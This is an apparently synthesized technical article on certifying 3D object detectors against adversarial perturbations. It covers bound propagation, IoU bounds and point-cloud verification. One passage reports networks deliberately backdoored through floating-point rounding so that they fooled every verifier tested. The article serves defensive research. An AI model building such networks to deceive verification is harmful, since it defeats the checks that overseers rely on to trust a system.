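# Verifying the adversarial robustness of 3D object detectors: what formal certification can and cannot guarantee for perception

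## What does a 3D object detector compute, and what would a proof about it say?

A 3D object detector is a program, built around a neural network, that turns a vehicle's sensor measurements into a list of labelled boxes in space. Each box represents one car, pedestrian or cyclist and has a position, size, heading and confidence score. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that a self-driving vehicle's decision and route-planning software uses the output of perception rather than raw sensor data. A mistake in the list of boxes can therefore affect braking and steering.

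Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to cause a wrong output. Such an input could make a detector omit a car from its output or place the car's box a metre away from the car. Researchers can search for these inputs by attacking the detector, but if one attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification aims to prove that no change within a stated set can cause the failure. Such a proof is called a certificate, a term that also covers guarantees with a small, stated probability of error.

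### From a LiDAR scan to a list of boxes

A LiDAR sensor sends out infrared laser pulses and records the echoes. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and usually a reflectance value. A full scan is an unordered set of these points, called a point cloud. The cloud is dense near the vehicle, sparse far away, and empty behind objects that blocked the beam.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector simple enough to follow from end to end. It lays a grid of 0.16 m squares over the ground and groups the LiDAR points above each square into a "pillar". Other detectors also divide the space vertically, into small boxes called voxels. For cars, the grid reaches 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to each side, which makes 220,000 squares. A scan from the LiDAR used in the paper's experiments puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them.

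The detector describes each point by nine numbers: its coordinates, its reflectance, and its offsets from the pillar's centre and from the average position of the pillar's points. A small network layer turns these into 64 features per point, and for each feature the detector keeps only the largest value in the pillar. Taking the maximum lets the detector handle points in any order, but it also means that a single extra point can change a pillar's features.

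The pillars then go back to their places on the grid and form a 64-channel image of the scene from above. A backbone, a stack of ordinary image-processing layers, extracts patterns from this image at several scales. The detection head compares the result with "anchors", template boxes of typical car size (3.9 m by 1.6 m by 1.5 m) that it places across the grid in two orientations. The published settings produce about 110,000 candidate boxes. For each one, the head computes a class score and seven corrections. Applying these to the anchor gives the three coordinates of the box's centre and its width, length, height and heading.

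Many candidate boxes will describe the same car. To reduce this duplication, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

Some of these steps make proofs difficult. A point that moves by a millimetre can cross a grid line into a different pillar. If a pillar holds more than 100 points, the program picks 100 at random, so the same scan can give different outputs on different runs. NMS can also switch from one box to another when a tiny change in their scores reverses their order.

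Detectors have improved a great deal since 2018, but their stages are much the same. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs that replace the anchors with a map of likely object centres or use a transformer as the detection head.

Camera-only detectors have to produce the same seven numbers from pixels. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call depth estimation from one image an ill-posed problem, because the image alone does not determine how far away things are. On cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, the camera-only detector MonoCon has an average precision (a combined score for missed and false detections) of 19%, against 78% for the LiDAR detector SECOND. Fusion detectors use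 both sensors. One of them, CLOCs, combines SECOND with an image detector and reaches 81%. An attacker may be able to alter both inputs to a fusion detector, so a proof has to cover changes to both.

### How far off can a box be?

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

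IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the predicted box for a car 4.0 m long and 1.8 m wide has the right size and heading but sits *d* metres too far forward, the overlap is 4 − *d* metres long and the two boxes together span 4 + *d* metres. Width and height cancel out, so the IoU is (4 − *d*)/(4 + *d*). An IoU threshold of 0.7 therefore allows an error of about 0.71 m lengthwise. The same calculation with 1.8 in place of 4 allows only about 0.32 m sideways.

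Errors also add up. A box 0.4 m too far forward has an IoU of 0.82, and one 0.2 m too far to the side has 0.80, but a box with both errors has 0.67 and fails. A perfectly centred box that is 13% too large in every dimension also fails.

The 0.7 threshold comes from KITTI. Its page *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* lists a required overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Those figures are for 2D boxes in the image, while the 3D benchmark on *Object Detection Evaluation* scores the overlap of 3D boxes. Even a threshold of 0.5 leaves little room for error on pedestrians, because they are small. A pedestrian box of 0.8 m by 0.6 m can be off by at most 0.27 m along its longer side or 0.20 m along its shorter side. Song and colleagues explain that nuScenes, another large driving dataset, matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU.

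A guaranteed IoU would also not rule out a reversed heading, which matters on the road. A box in exactly the right place but facing backwards still has an IoU of 1. Lang and colleagues had to add a separate output to their network to tell the two directions apart. Chandorkar and colleagues' attacks on four detectors degraded heading estimates more than position or size estimates, even for objects that the detectors still found and labelled correctly.

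### What one might want to prove

Write *x* for the clean input and S(*x*) for the perturbation set, meaning the exact set of changed inputs that the guarantee is to cover. For any input *x′* in that set, let *s*(*x′*) be the confidence of the highest-scoring box for the object, B(*x′*) that box, and B\* the true box. One property worth proving is that the detector still finds the object with at least some confidence η:

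min *s*(*x′*) ≥ η, over all *x′* in S(*x*)

Another is that the box stays accurate to at least some IoU *v*:

min IoU(B(*x′*), B\*) ≥ *v*, over all *x′* in S(*x*)

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify both properties for a car ahead of the vehicle, usually with η = 0.8. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, certify only the IoU property, on images of runways seen from landing aircraft and on handwritten digits. They explain that this property is harder to handle because IoU is neither convex, concave nor piecewise linear, and verification tools are mostly built for linear properties.

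A detector can reliably find a car without always placing it accurately. Huang and colleagues tested a fusion detector called FocalsConv in 62 simulated scenes in which the car ahead could turn by up to 15° either way. They certified detection in every scene, but in each one they also found an angle at which the predicted box's IoU with the true box was below 0.5.

A third property is that no false object appears. Kim and Kaur point out that a phantom obstacle may trigger emergency braking and injure the passengers. To prove that nothing appears on an empty road, one must show that every candidate box over that road stays below the confidence threshold, whereas a proof that a car stays on the list can follow only the boxes around that car.

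For any of these properties, a proof's guarantee depends on where in the program the property applies. A proof about the network's raw output can be correct even if NMS later deletes the box. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, which deals with objects that disappear from the output of the YOLO family of image detectors, therefore includes NMS in what it verifies.

### Which changes does the proof cover?

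Most work on certification uses norm-bounded sets, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define as all inputs within a distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value or point coordinate may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the straight-line distance between the two inputs, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. The same ε therefore allows much larger total changes under the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a colour image of 64 by 87 pixels has 16,704 values, and changing each by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of about 129ε.

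Some sets of perturbations contain others. Cohen and colleagues consider noise, where each pixel may change separately, and brightness, where all pixels change by the same amount. Every brightness change of size ε is also a noise pattern of size ε, so a certificate for the noise also covers the brightness change, but a certificate for brightness does not cover the noise. The set of brightness changes is far smaller, and on the runway images they could examine brightness changes ten times as large as the noise.

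An attacker can also add points to a point cloud or remove them. A norm does not describe these changes well, since the original and altered clouds no longer have the same number of points. The natural set here is every cloud that an attacker can make by adding or deleting at most *k* points. The choice of set can change which detector looks more robust. In experiments by Chandorkar and colleagues on nuScenes, an attack that added points reduced PointPillars' average precision on cars by 85%, while an attack that moved points reduced it by 10%. For CenterPoint, a voxel detector, the reductions were 4% and 66%.

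The scene can also change physically, as when a car turns or stands further away. Huang and colleagues describe such a change by a single number, an angle or a distance, and the set contains the images and point clouds for every value in a range. Turning the car a few degrees changes many pixels by a lot, so the resulting image lies far outside any small norm-bounded set. But the set of turned cars includes no added noise, so a certificate for it does not cover even faint noise. The true box B\* must also turn with the car, whereas Cohen and colleagues can assume that noise and lighting leave it in place.

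### Soundness, completeness and the true rate

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that runs an attack and reports the detector as robust whenever the attack finds no counterexample is complete, but its report is not a proof because the attack can miss counterexamples. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete would settle every case correctly.

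Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, and that the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Methods for larger networks therefore give up completeness but remain sound. Bound propagation, for example, computes ranges guaranteed to contain every value in the network, but the ranges may be too wide to prove anything. A failure to certify a detector can therefore mean either that the detector is fragile or only that the method was too coarse.

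A proof that is sound for the mathematical network may not hold for the network running in a vehicle, because verifiers typically assume exact real numbers and the vehicle's computer rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. The backdoors were deliberate, so they do not show that ordinary detectors fail this way.

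Suppose now that we run both a sound verifier and an attack on a set of test scenes. The certified rate is the share of scenes with a certificate, and the attacked rate is the share that survive the attack. Every certified scene is truly robust, and every truly robust scene survives any attack, so

certified rate ≤ true robustness ≤ attacked rate

A better verifier raises the lower figure, and a stronger attack lowers the upper one. The gap between them is the share of scenes that have been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

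This holds only if both rates are for the same model, property and perturbation set, which are easy to mix up. When Huang and colleagues let the car ahead turn by up to 30°, their attack left CLOCs with a confident detection in 3% of scenes. Their certified rate of 50% is for a different model, a smoothed detector that outputs the median of CLOCs's results on many noisy copies of the input. The smoothed detector also scored 50% under attack, so the two bounds are equal and the true rate is known, at the certificates' 95% confidence level. For an IoU above 0.5, the same smoothed detector had a certified rate of 53% and an attacked rate of 98%, which leaves 28 of the 62 scenes undecided.

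A certificate and an attack can cover different perturbation sets even when their numerical sizes are equal. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), from another field, compares an ℓ2 certificate with an ℓ∞ attack of the same numerical size, and rightly calls the result a consistency check, not a proof. The ℓ∞ set is larger, so the certificate could still have been correct even if the attack had pushed the attacked rate below the certified rate.

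The certified and attacked detection rates also need the same denominator. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector had already missed on clean data, which is sensible for measuring the attack. If a detector finds 80 of 100 cars on clean data and 60 under attack, its attacked rate is 75% of the cars it first found, or 60% of all cars. A certified rate of 65% of all cars would look plausible beside the 75%, but it would be impossible because it exceeds the 60% of all cars detected under attack.

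Checking scene by scene is safer than comparing averages, because one successful attack on a certified scene is enough to expose a mistake. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) checks images of handwritten digits this way, comparing the size of change it certifies for each image with the size at which an attack succeeds. On average, the attack needed changes 3.4 times as large as the certified size.

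If a certificate and an attack contradict each other on the same terms, there is an error in the proof, the code, or the claim that the terms were the same. A certificate with a stated error probability may also be wrong by chance. The counterexample normally takes precedence, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a valid counterexample overrules another tool's claim of proof in the competition, and that a wrong answer loses 150 points while a right one earns 10.

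The absence of a contradiction is weaker evidence, since the attack may have been too weak to find one. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou reported success in the 2023 contest on 100% of a benchmark for which no participant had a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. So Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that common attacks miss, and ran the leading verifiers on them. They found bugs in Marabou, and in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which later took first and second place in the 2025 contest.

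## How are worst-case bounds carried through a detector to its boxes?

A perturbation set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing the detector on all of them is impossible. Bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and produces a range for every score and box coordinate. A final step converts those ranges into a guaranteed IoU. The detectors that researchers have verified this way predict 2D boxes in camera images, but much of the method would also work for 3D boxes.

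### Interval bound propagation

Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + 0.5)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.2

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Let *y* be the amount by which a candidate box's score exceeds the confidence threshold, and suppose an attacker can choose any *x* from −1 to 1. To certify that the box stays above the threshold, a verifier must prove that *y* is positive for every such *x*.

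The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used it to train image classifiers. IBP describes each range by a centre and a radius. It passes the centre through a layer of weighted sums like any ordinary input, and multiplies the radius by the absolute values of the weights. Here *x* has centre 0 and radius 1, so the input to the first neuron's ReLU lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the input to the second's lies between −1 and 1. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of each range. That puts *h*₁ between 0 and 1.5, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1. The resulting range for *y* runs from 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8 to 1.5 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.7.

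The proof fails even though the network is safe. The true value of *y* is 0.2 when *x* is below −0.5, rises to 0.7 at *x* = 0, and stays there. IBP gets −0.8 because it handles the two neurons separately, although both depend on the same *x*. Reaching −0.8 would require both *h*₁ = 0, which happens only when *x* is at most −0.5, and *h*₂ = 1, which happens only at *x* = 1.

In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer. IBP is attractive because it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. This made it fast enough for Gowal and colleagues to compute the bounds during training and penalise networks with loose bounds. On handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reduced the share of test images without a proof of correct classification from 19.3%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%. On small versions of ordinary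 photographs, the share was still 93.9%, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255.

### Straight lines instead of ranges

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, a step called linear relaxation. If the ReLU's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

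ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

ReLU(*z*) ≥ α*z*, for any α between 0 and 1

CROWN sets α = 1 if *u* is at least as large as |*l*| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. If 0 is not strictly inside the range, the ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. In the example, *h*₁ counts positively towards *y*, so a lower bound on *y* needs the lower line for *h*₁, which is *x* + 0.5. *h*₂ counts negatively and needs its upper line, 0.5(*x* + 1). Substituting both gives

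*y* ≥ (*x* + 0.5) − 0.5(*x* + 1) + 0.2 = 0.5*x* + 0.2

For *x* between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at least −0.3. This bound is better than −0.8 because part of the *x* in one neuron cancels part of the *x* in the other. Later versions of CROWN adjust α to get the best bound. With α = 0.5, the *x* terms cancel completely and the bound rises to −0.05. No other choice of lines gives a higher bound here, so the proof still fails narrowly.

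Zhang and colleagues certified changes up to 26% larger than the previous method of this type could. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, computing a certified bound took about a minute on one processor core.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, here *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0 for the second neuron. If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*₂ = *x* and *h*₁ = *x* + 0.5, so *y* = 0.7. If *x* < 0, then *h*₂ = 0, and since *h*₁ is never negative, *y* is at least 0.2. *y* is therefore positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

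A verifier that cannot settle a case splits it again on another neuron. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that the method is complete once it has split every ReLU whose input range includes both signs. But 20 such neurons can produce about a million cases, and 40 about a trillion. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers therefore depend heavily on heuristics to discard impossible cases and limit how many new ones they create.

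Splits also cause a problem for CROWN. In the example, the condition *x* ≥ 0 simply shortens the input range. In a network with thousands of inputs, the condition involves a weighted sum of many of them, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. Wang and colleagues solve this with a nonnegative multiplier β. Suppose we want the minimum of *x* on the range from −1 to 1, given that *x* ≥ 0. A verifier that ignores the condition gets −1. But whenever the condition holds, *x* ≥ *x* − β*x*, so any lower bound on (1 − β)*x* is also valid for *x*. With β = 1, the bound is 0, which is the correct minimum. Their program searches for good values of α and β together.

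On a common set of test problems, this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than older versions that used general-purpose linear programming. If the program runs out of time, the lowest bound over the unfinished cases is still sound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls combining linear bounds with branch and bound the state of the art, partly because a graphics processor can process many cases in parallel.

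### Why a box is harder than a class label

To prove that a classifier's answer won't change, a verifier shows that the right class always scores higher than every other class. The difference between two scores is linear, so the verifier can treat it as one more layer of the network, and CROWN can propagate linear bounds from that layer back to the input. IoU is not a linear function of the box coordinates, so it can't be added as a linear layer in the same way.

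The difficulty appears even in one dimension. Suppose the true object extends from 0 to 4 and the predicted box extends from 0 to *e*. The IoU is *e*/4 until *e* reaches 4 and 4/*e* after that. It rises and then falls, so it is not monotone. It is not convex because it peaks at *e* = 4, and it is not concave because 4/*e* curves upward beyond the peak.

Now suppose that bound propagation has placed the predicted left end somewhere in [−0.2, 0.2] and the right end in [3.8, 4.2]. The overlap with the true extent is at least 3.6, and the predicted length is at most 4.4. The union is the true length plus the predicted length minus the overlap, so it is at most 4 + 4.4 − 3.6 = 4.8. Bounding the two quantities separately therefore gives

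IoU ≥ 3.6 / 4.8 = 0.75

The worst box in these ranges is [0.2, 3.8], with an IoU of 3.6/4 = 0.90. The bound is lower because it combines an overlap of 3.6 with a box length of 4.4, which cannot occur together. A box of length 4.4 covers the whole object, so its overlap is 4. The bound for the two neurons was loose for the same reason.

Cohen and colleagues took the first step towards solving this for runway detection, with a method they first called IBP IoU and later VerifIoU. They showed that, wherever the other edges are, IoU rises when one edge of the box moves towards the corresponding true edge and falls when it moves away. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range. An image box has four edges, so the method only has to check 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the ranges are so wide that the left and right edges could swap places, the bound is 0.

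Cohen and colleagues combined the exact IoU bound with CROWN on a small network that outputs the four coordinates of a runway, and required an IoU of at least 0.5. With pixel noise of 0.0006, they certified 75% of the boxes, against 2.8% when they bounded intersection and union separately. The bounds on the network also had to be tight. When they used IBP instead of CROWN, they certified no boxes, even with the exact IoU bound.

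Cohen and colleagues could certify only very small changes. The certified rate had fallen to 27.8% at a noise level of 0.0008, which is about a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also followed one landing approach under a small brightness change. The guaranteed IoU dropped as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was too far away, and they call the network unstable there. However, 0.34 is a lower bound from an incomplete method, so the true worst-case IoU may be higher.

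### Building the IoU test into the network

A different approach is to turn the IoU condition into something that existing verifiers accept. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, start from the fact that a verifier rarely needs the IoU's value, only whether it exceeds a threshold τ. They rewrite the condition without a division:

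overlap − τ × union > 0

They then add layers to the network that compute the left-hand side, and ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the result is positive.

In one dimension, with τ = 0.8 and the ranges from before, separate bounds give 3.6 − 0.8 × 4.8 = −0.24, which is negative and so can't prove that the threshold is met. CROWN's lines give a lower bound of 0.04 + 0.1 × (predicted length), which is at least 0.40 because the predicted length is at least 3.6. They can prove any threshold below 0.90, as the exact method can. But in two dimensions, the overlap is an unknown width times an unknown height, so the verifier must also approximate this product.

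On handwritten digits placed in a larger image, Elboher and colleagues settled 423 of 680 cases, proving 183 safe and finding counterexamples for the other 240. The best version of Cohen and colleagues' method that they tested cannot produce counterexamples, but it proved 240 cases safe. On runways the older method's lead in proofs was larger, at 263 to 135. The new formulation is therefore better at exposing fragile cases but worse than exact IoU bounds at certifying robust ones.

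Elboher and colleagues also tested how the IoU threshold affects certification. With pixel changes of 0.0001, they certified all 100 traffic-sign images at a threshold of 0.5, 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Most results in this field use 0.5, but KITTI requires 0.7 for cars.

Their paper also covers false objects and misclassification, meaning that no predicted box has both a good position and the right class for the object. To rule out misclassification, they run separate proofs for the box and the class and require both to succeed. But all their networks output exactly one box for exactly one object, so missing the object and reporting a false one are the same event. Such a network can't report an empty scene, and a proof about it gives no information about phantom obstacles.

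### IoUCert and detectors with anchors

The networks in both studies output box coordinates directly. Practical detectors instead compute corrections to many anchors, as PointPillars does. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, March 2026) verified small versions of SSD and YOLO, two well-known families of image detectors that work this way.

These detectors use nonlinear formulas to turn their outputs into boxes. SSD, for example, multiplies the anchor's width by an exponential function of one output. This function always increases, so evaluating it at both ends of the output's range gives the exact range of widths, whereas approximating it with straight lines would loosen the bounds. The same is true of the height and the two coordinates of the centre.

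The last step is to convert centres and widths to edges without losing information. Suppose that in one dimension the centre lies in [1.9, 2.1] and the width in [3.8, 4.2]. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and the right edge lies in [3.8, 4.2]. These ranges alone allow the worst box from the earlier example, [0.2, 3.8], but the network cannot produce that box here because its width of 3.6 is below the minimum of 3.8. Brückner and colleagues' coordinate transformation searches over the edges but keeps the original limits, rewritten as limits on the sum of the two edges (twice the centre) and on their difference (the width). The worst box that satisfies them is [0.2, 4.0] or its mirror image, which raises the guaranteed IoU from 0.90 to 0.95.

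Finding the worst box takes a fixed number of checks. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU can each occur only where two of the limits meet, where a limit crosses the position of a true edge, or where both edges match the true box. These cases give 13 candidate pairs of left and right edges and 13 pairs of top and bottom edges, for a total of 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. IoUCert discards the boxes that break a limit and computes the IoU of the rest.

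The detector also has to pick one of its many boxes. If one box's score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score highest. IoUCert therefore keeps every box whose maximum possible score reaches the highest guaranteed minimum, and requires all of them to have the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap. IoUCert runs on the verifier Venus, which splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to decide.

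Brückner and colleagues tested four networks, each on 50 images that it handled correctly before any change. The SSD model has 11.3 million parameters and finds runways in images of 128 by 128 pixels. The two YOLOv3 models have 8.7 million parameters each and find runways at two resolutions. The YOLOv2 model has a much reduced backbone and finds everyday objects. It comes from the verification competition, where, according to Kaulen and colleagues, the property requires only that at least one raw output box still predicts the object. The table shows how many of the 50 images Brückner and colleagues proved robust to brightness changes of three sizes, and the mean time per image.

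| Network | Size 0.1 | Size 0.3 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |
| YOLOv2, reduced | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |

The program found a counterexample for all but three of the other images in the table. It ran out of time on those three, all for SSD at size 0.5. In every other cell the certified rate equals the attacked rate, so the true robustness on those 50 images is known. Results for contrast were similar or better at these sizes, with 30 SSD images proved robust at size 0.3. The YOLOv3 models resisted motion blur best. At the largest horizontal blur, 49 of the 50 images at the higher resolution were still provably robust.

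These sizes are much larger than the 0.0008 that Cohen and colleagues reached with noise, but brightness, contrast and blur changes form far smaller sets than noise does. Brückner and colleagues did not test noise that changes each pixel separately, so their certificates do not cover the typical adversarial attack on an image.

They also changed the networks to make them easier to verify. Detectors often shrink an image with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Verifiers have to approximate this step, whereas averaging is linear and needs no approximation. Replacing max pooling with averaging reduced the low-resolution YOLOv3's average precision only from 86.9% to 86.6%, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For brightness changes of 0.3, the version with averaging had 50 proofs at 56 seconds each. The version with max pooling had 15 proofs and 33 timeouts, with a mean time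 of 27 minutes.

The exact IoU bound mattered much less than this. Brückner and colleagues also ran their program with Cohen and colleagues' IoU bound in place of their own. Their own bound gave IoU ranges more than 50% narrower, but for SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, the mean time was 731 seconds with their bound and 739 with Cohen and colleagues'. This is probably because splitting narrows the ranges for the edges, and the two bounds differ little when those ranges are narrow. A good IoU bound is thus most valuable when a verifier makes one pass through the network, as Cohen and colleagues' did, and can't split the problem.

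IoUCert's main restriction is that it handles one object per image. It replaces NMS with a simpler rule that keeps only the top-scoring box. NMS never deletes that box, so Brückner and colleagues argue that the replacement loses no generality. But NMS may also leave a second, false box elsewhere in the image, and they acknowledge in their appendix that the simpler rule can then count a result as correct when the full detector's output is wrong. The certificate therefore guarantees that the top-scoring box is right, but not that the detector reports no false objects. Checking NMS itself has so far required sampling. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more resistant to attack, describes formal verification of detectors as still limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

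### What changes for a 3D box

To the four numbers of an image box, a 3D box adds a position and a size in the third dimension, and a heading.

Several steps would carry over to a LiDAR detector such as PointPillars with little change. Its backbone and detection head are ordinary image layers that work on a view from above, so IBP, CROWN and branch and bound apply to them directly. The rule for choosing possible top-scoring boxes also carries over, because it uses only the scores. The exact conversion from outputs to centres and sizes works too, provided that each centre coordinate and each dimension depends on a single output and either always rises or always falls as that output increases. The earlier stages carry over less easily, because they sort points into pillars and take the largest value in each, much as max pooling does.

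If the boxes had no heading, the IoU bound would also extend easily to three dimensions. The overlap would be a product of three lengths instead of two, and the same argument would give 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 boxes to check. The network's ranges would have to be narrower, though, because errors in three dimensions multiply. For a car 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, if each face of the predicted box is certain to lie within 11 cm of the true face, the exact minimum IoU is 0.71, just above KITTI's threshold for cars. Bounding the intersection and the union separately gives only 0.43.

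Heading is the main obstacle. When the predicted box can turn, its overlap with the true box seen from above becomes a polygon with up to eight corners, whose positions depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. The limits for length and width can no longer be treated separately, so the proof behind the 169 boxes doesn't apply. The angle is also too important to ignore, because for a car of this length and width, a heading error of 15° lowers the IoU to 0.74 even if everything else about the box is perfect.

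A verifier could split the range of headings into narrow slices, as branch and bound already does with other quantities. For each slice, it could bound the IoU using a region that every possible box covers and a larger region that contains every possible box. This would be sound, but each slice adds computation. Huang and colleagues have a bound for rotated 3D boxes, but they use it for smoothed detectors, where the ranges come from random sampling rather than bound propagation. Verifying that a detector can tell the front of a car from the back is easier, because PointPillars has a separate output for direction, which reduces the proof to a comparison of scores, as in classification.

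Newer detectors would be even harder to verify. Brückner and colleagues left out recent versions of YOLO because current verifiers struggle with attention layers, the main component of transformers, and with anchor-free detection heads, both of which recent 3D detectors also use.

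## What can be proved about networks that read point clouds?

Most certificates for networks that read raw points are for classifiers, which take the points of one isolated object and output a label such as "table" or "aeroplane". These classifiers are relevant to detection because PointPillars processes the points in each pillar in much the same way. Some certification methods propagate bounds through the network's layers, as methods for image networks do. Others have a network classify many small parts of the cloud, then count how many of its answers an attacker could change.

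### PointNet and its maximum

Almost all of this work verifies PointNet, a classifier from 2017. To give the same answer whatever order the points come in, PointNet runs the same small network on each point separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, verified a version in which five layers turn each point's three coordinates into 1,024 features. Taking the maximum leaves one list of 1,024 numbers, which three more layers turn into a score for each class. PointPillars also runs a shared network on each point and takes the maximum of each feature, but does so separately within each pillar.

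This PointNet has only about 0.8 million weights for 40 classes. But a cloud of 1,024 points produces about a million values just before the maximum is taken, and a verifier must bound all of them.

The maximum is also hard to bound tightly. A maximum over 1,024 points has up to 1,024 cases, one for each point that might have the largest value, compared with two for a ReLU. PointNet takes 1,024 of these maxima, so splitting the problem into cases quickly becomes impractical. Verifiers instead use linear relaxation, which bounds the maximum above and below with linear functions.

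A lower line is easy to find, because the maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs. An upper line is harder to find. Suppose *x*₁ lies in [−1, 0.25], *x*₂ lies in [0, 1], and *y* is the larger of the two. DeepPoly, a verifier similar to CROWN, uses the bound *y* ≤ 1, which is correct but ignores how *y* depends on *x*₂. If a later layer computes *y* − *x*₂, DeepPoly's upper bound on the result is 1, although the true maximum is 0.25.

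Lorenz and colleagues' verifier, 3DCertify, finds a sloping line instead:

*y* ≤ 0.25 + 0.75*x*₂

Subtracting *x*₂ now gives at most 0.25 − 0.25*x*₂, which is never more than 0.25, so the bound is exact. To find such lines, 3DCertify computes the convex hull of all possible combinations of inputs and output, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify divides the points into groups of up to 10, takes the maximum of each group, and then takes the maximum of the results in the same way.

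### Bounds for rotations and shifts

Lorenz and colleagues built 3DCertify mainly for changes that move all the points together, such as rotation. When an object turns by an angle θ about the vertical axis, a point at (*x*, *y*) moves to

(*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ)

When a point (*x*, *y*) rotates by a small angle θ, its new position is close to (*x* − *y*θ, *y* + *x*θ), which is linear in θ. 3DCertify uses this linear version and adds an allowance for the error. If a point at (1, 0) turns by up to 1° either way, it moves by up to 0.017, and the error is at most 0.00015. For 60° the allowance would be about 0.55, so 3DCertify divides a large range of angles into slices of 2° and verifies each slice separately. Because every point's position depends on the same θ, the verifier does not have to consider impossible clouds in which one point turns left while its neighbour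 turns right.

Lorenz and colleagues tested their method on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. With 64 points per object, it certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60° in either direction about the vertical axis. A simpler method, which computes a separate range for each coordinate and ignores that they all depend on the same angle, certified 54.3%. For rotations of up to 5° about all three axes at once, their method certified 58.7% and the simpler one certified none.

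The certified rate fell as the number of points grew. For turns of up to 3° about the vertical axis, without slices, 3DCertify certified 97.5% of objects with 16 points, 93.5% with 64 and 37.1% with 1,024. DeepPoly's bound on the maximum certified 28.1% of objects with 1,024 points. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each size, so part of the drop may come from the networks rather than the bounds.

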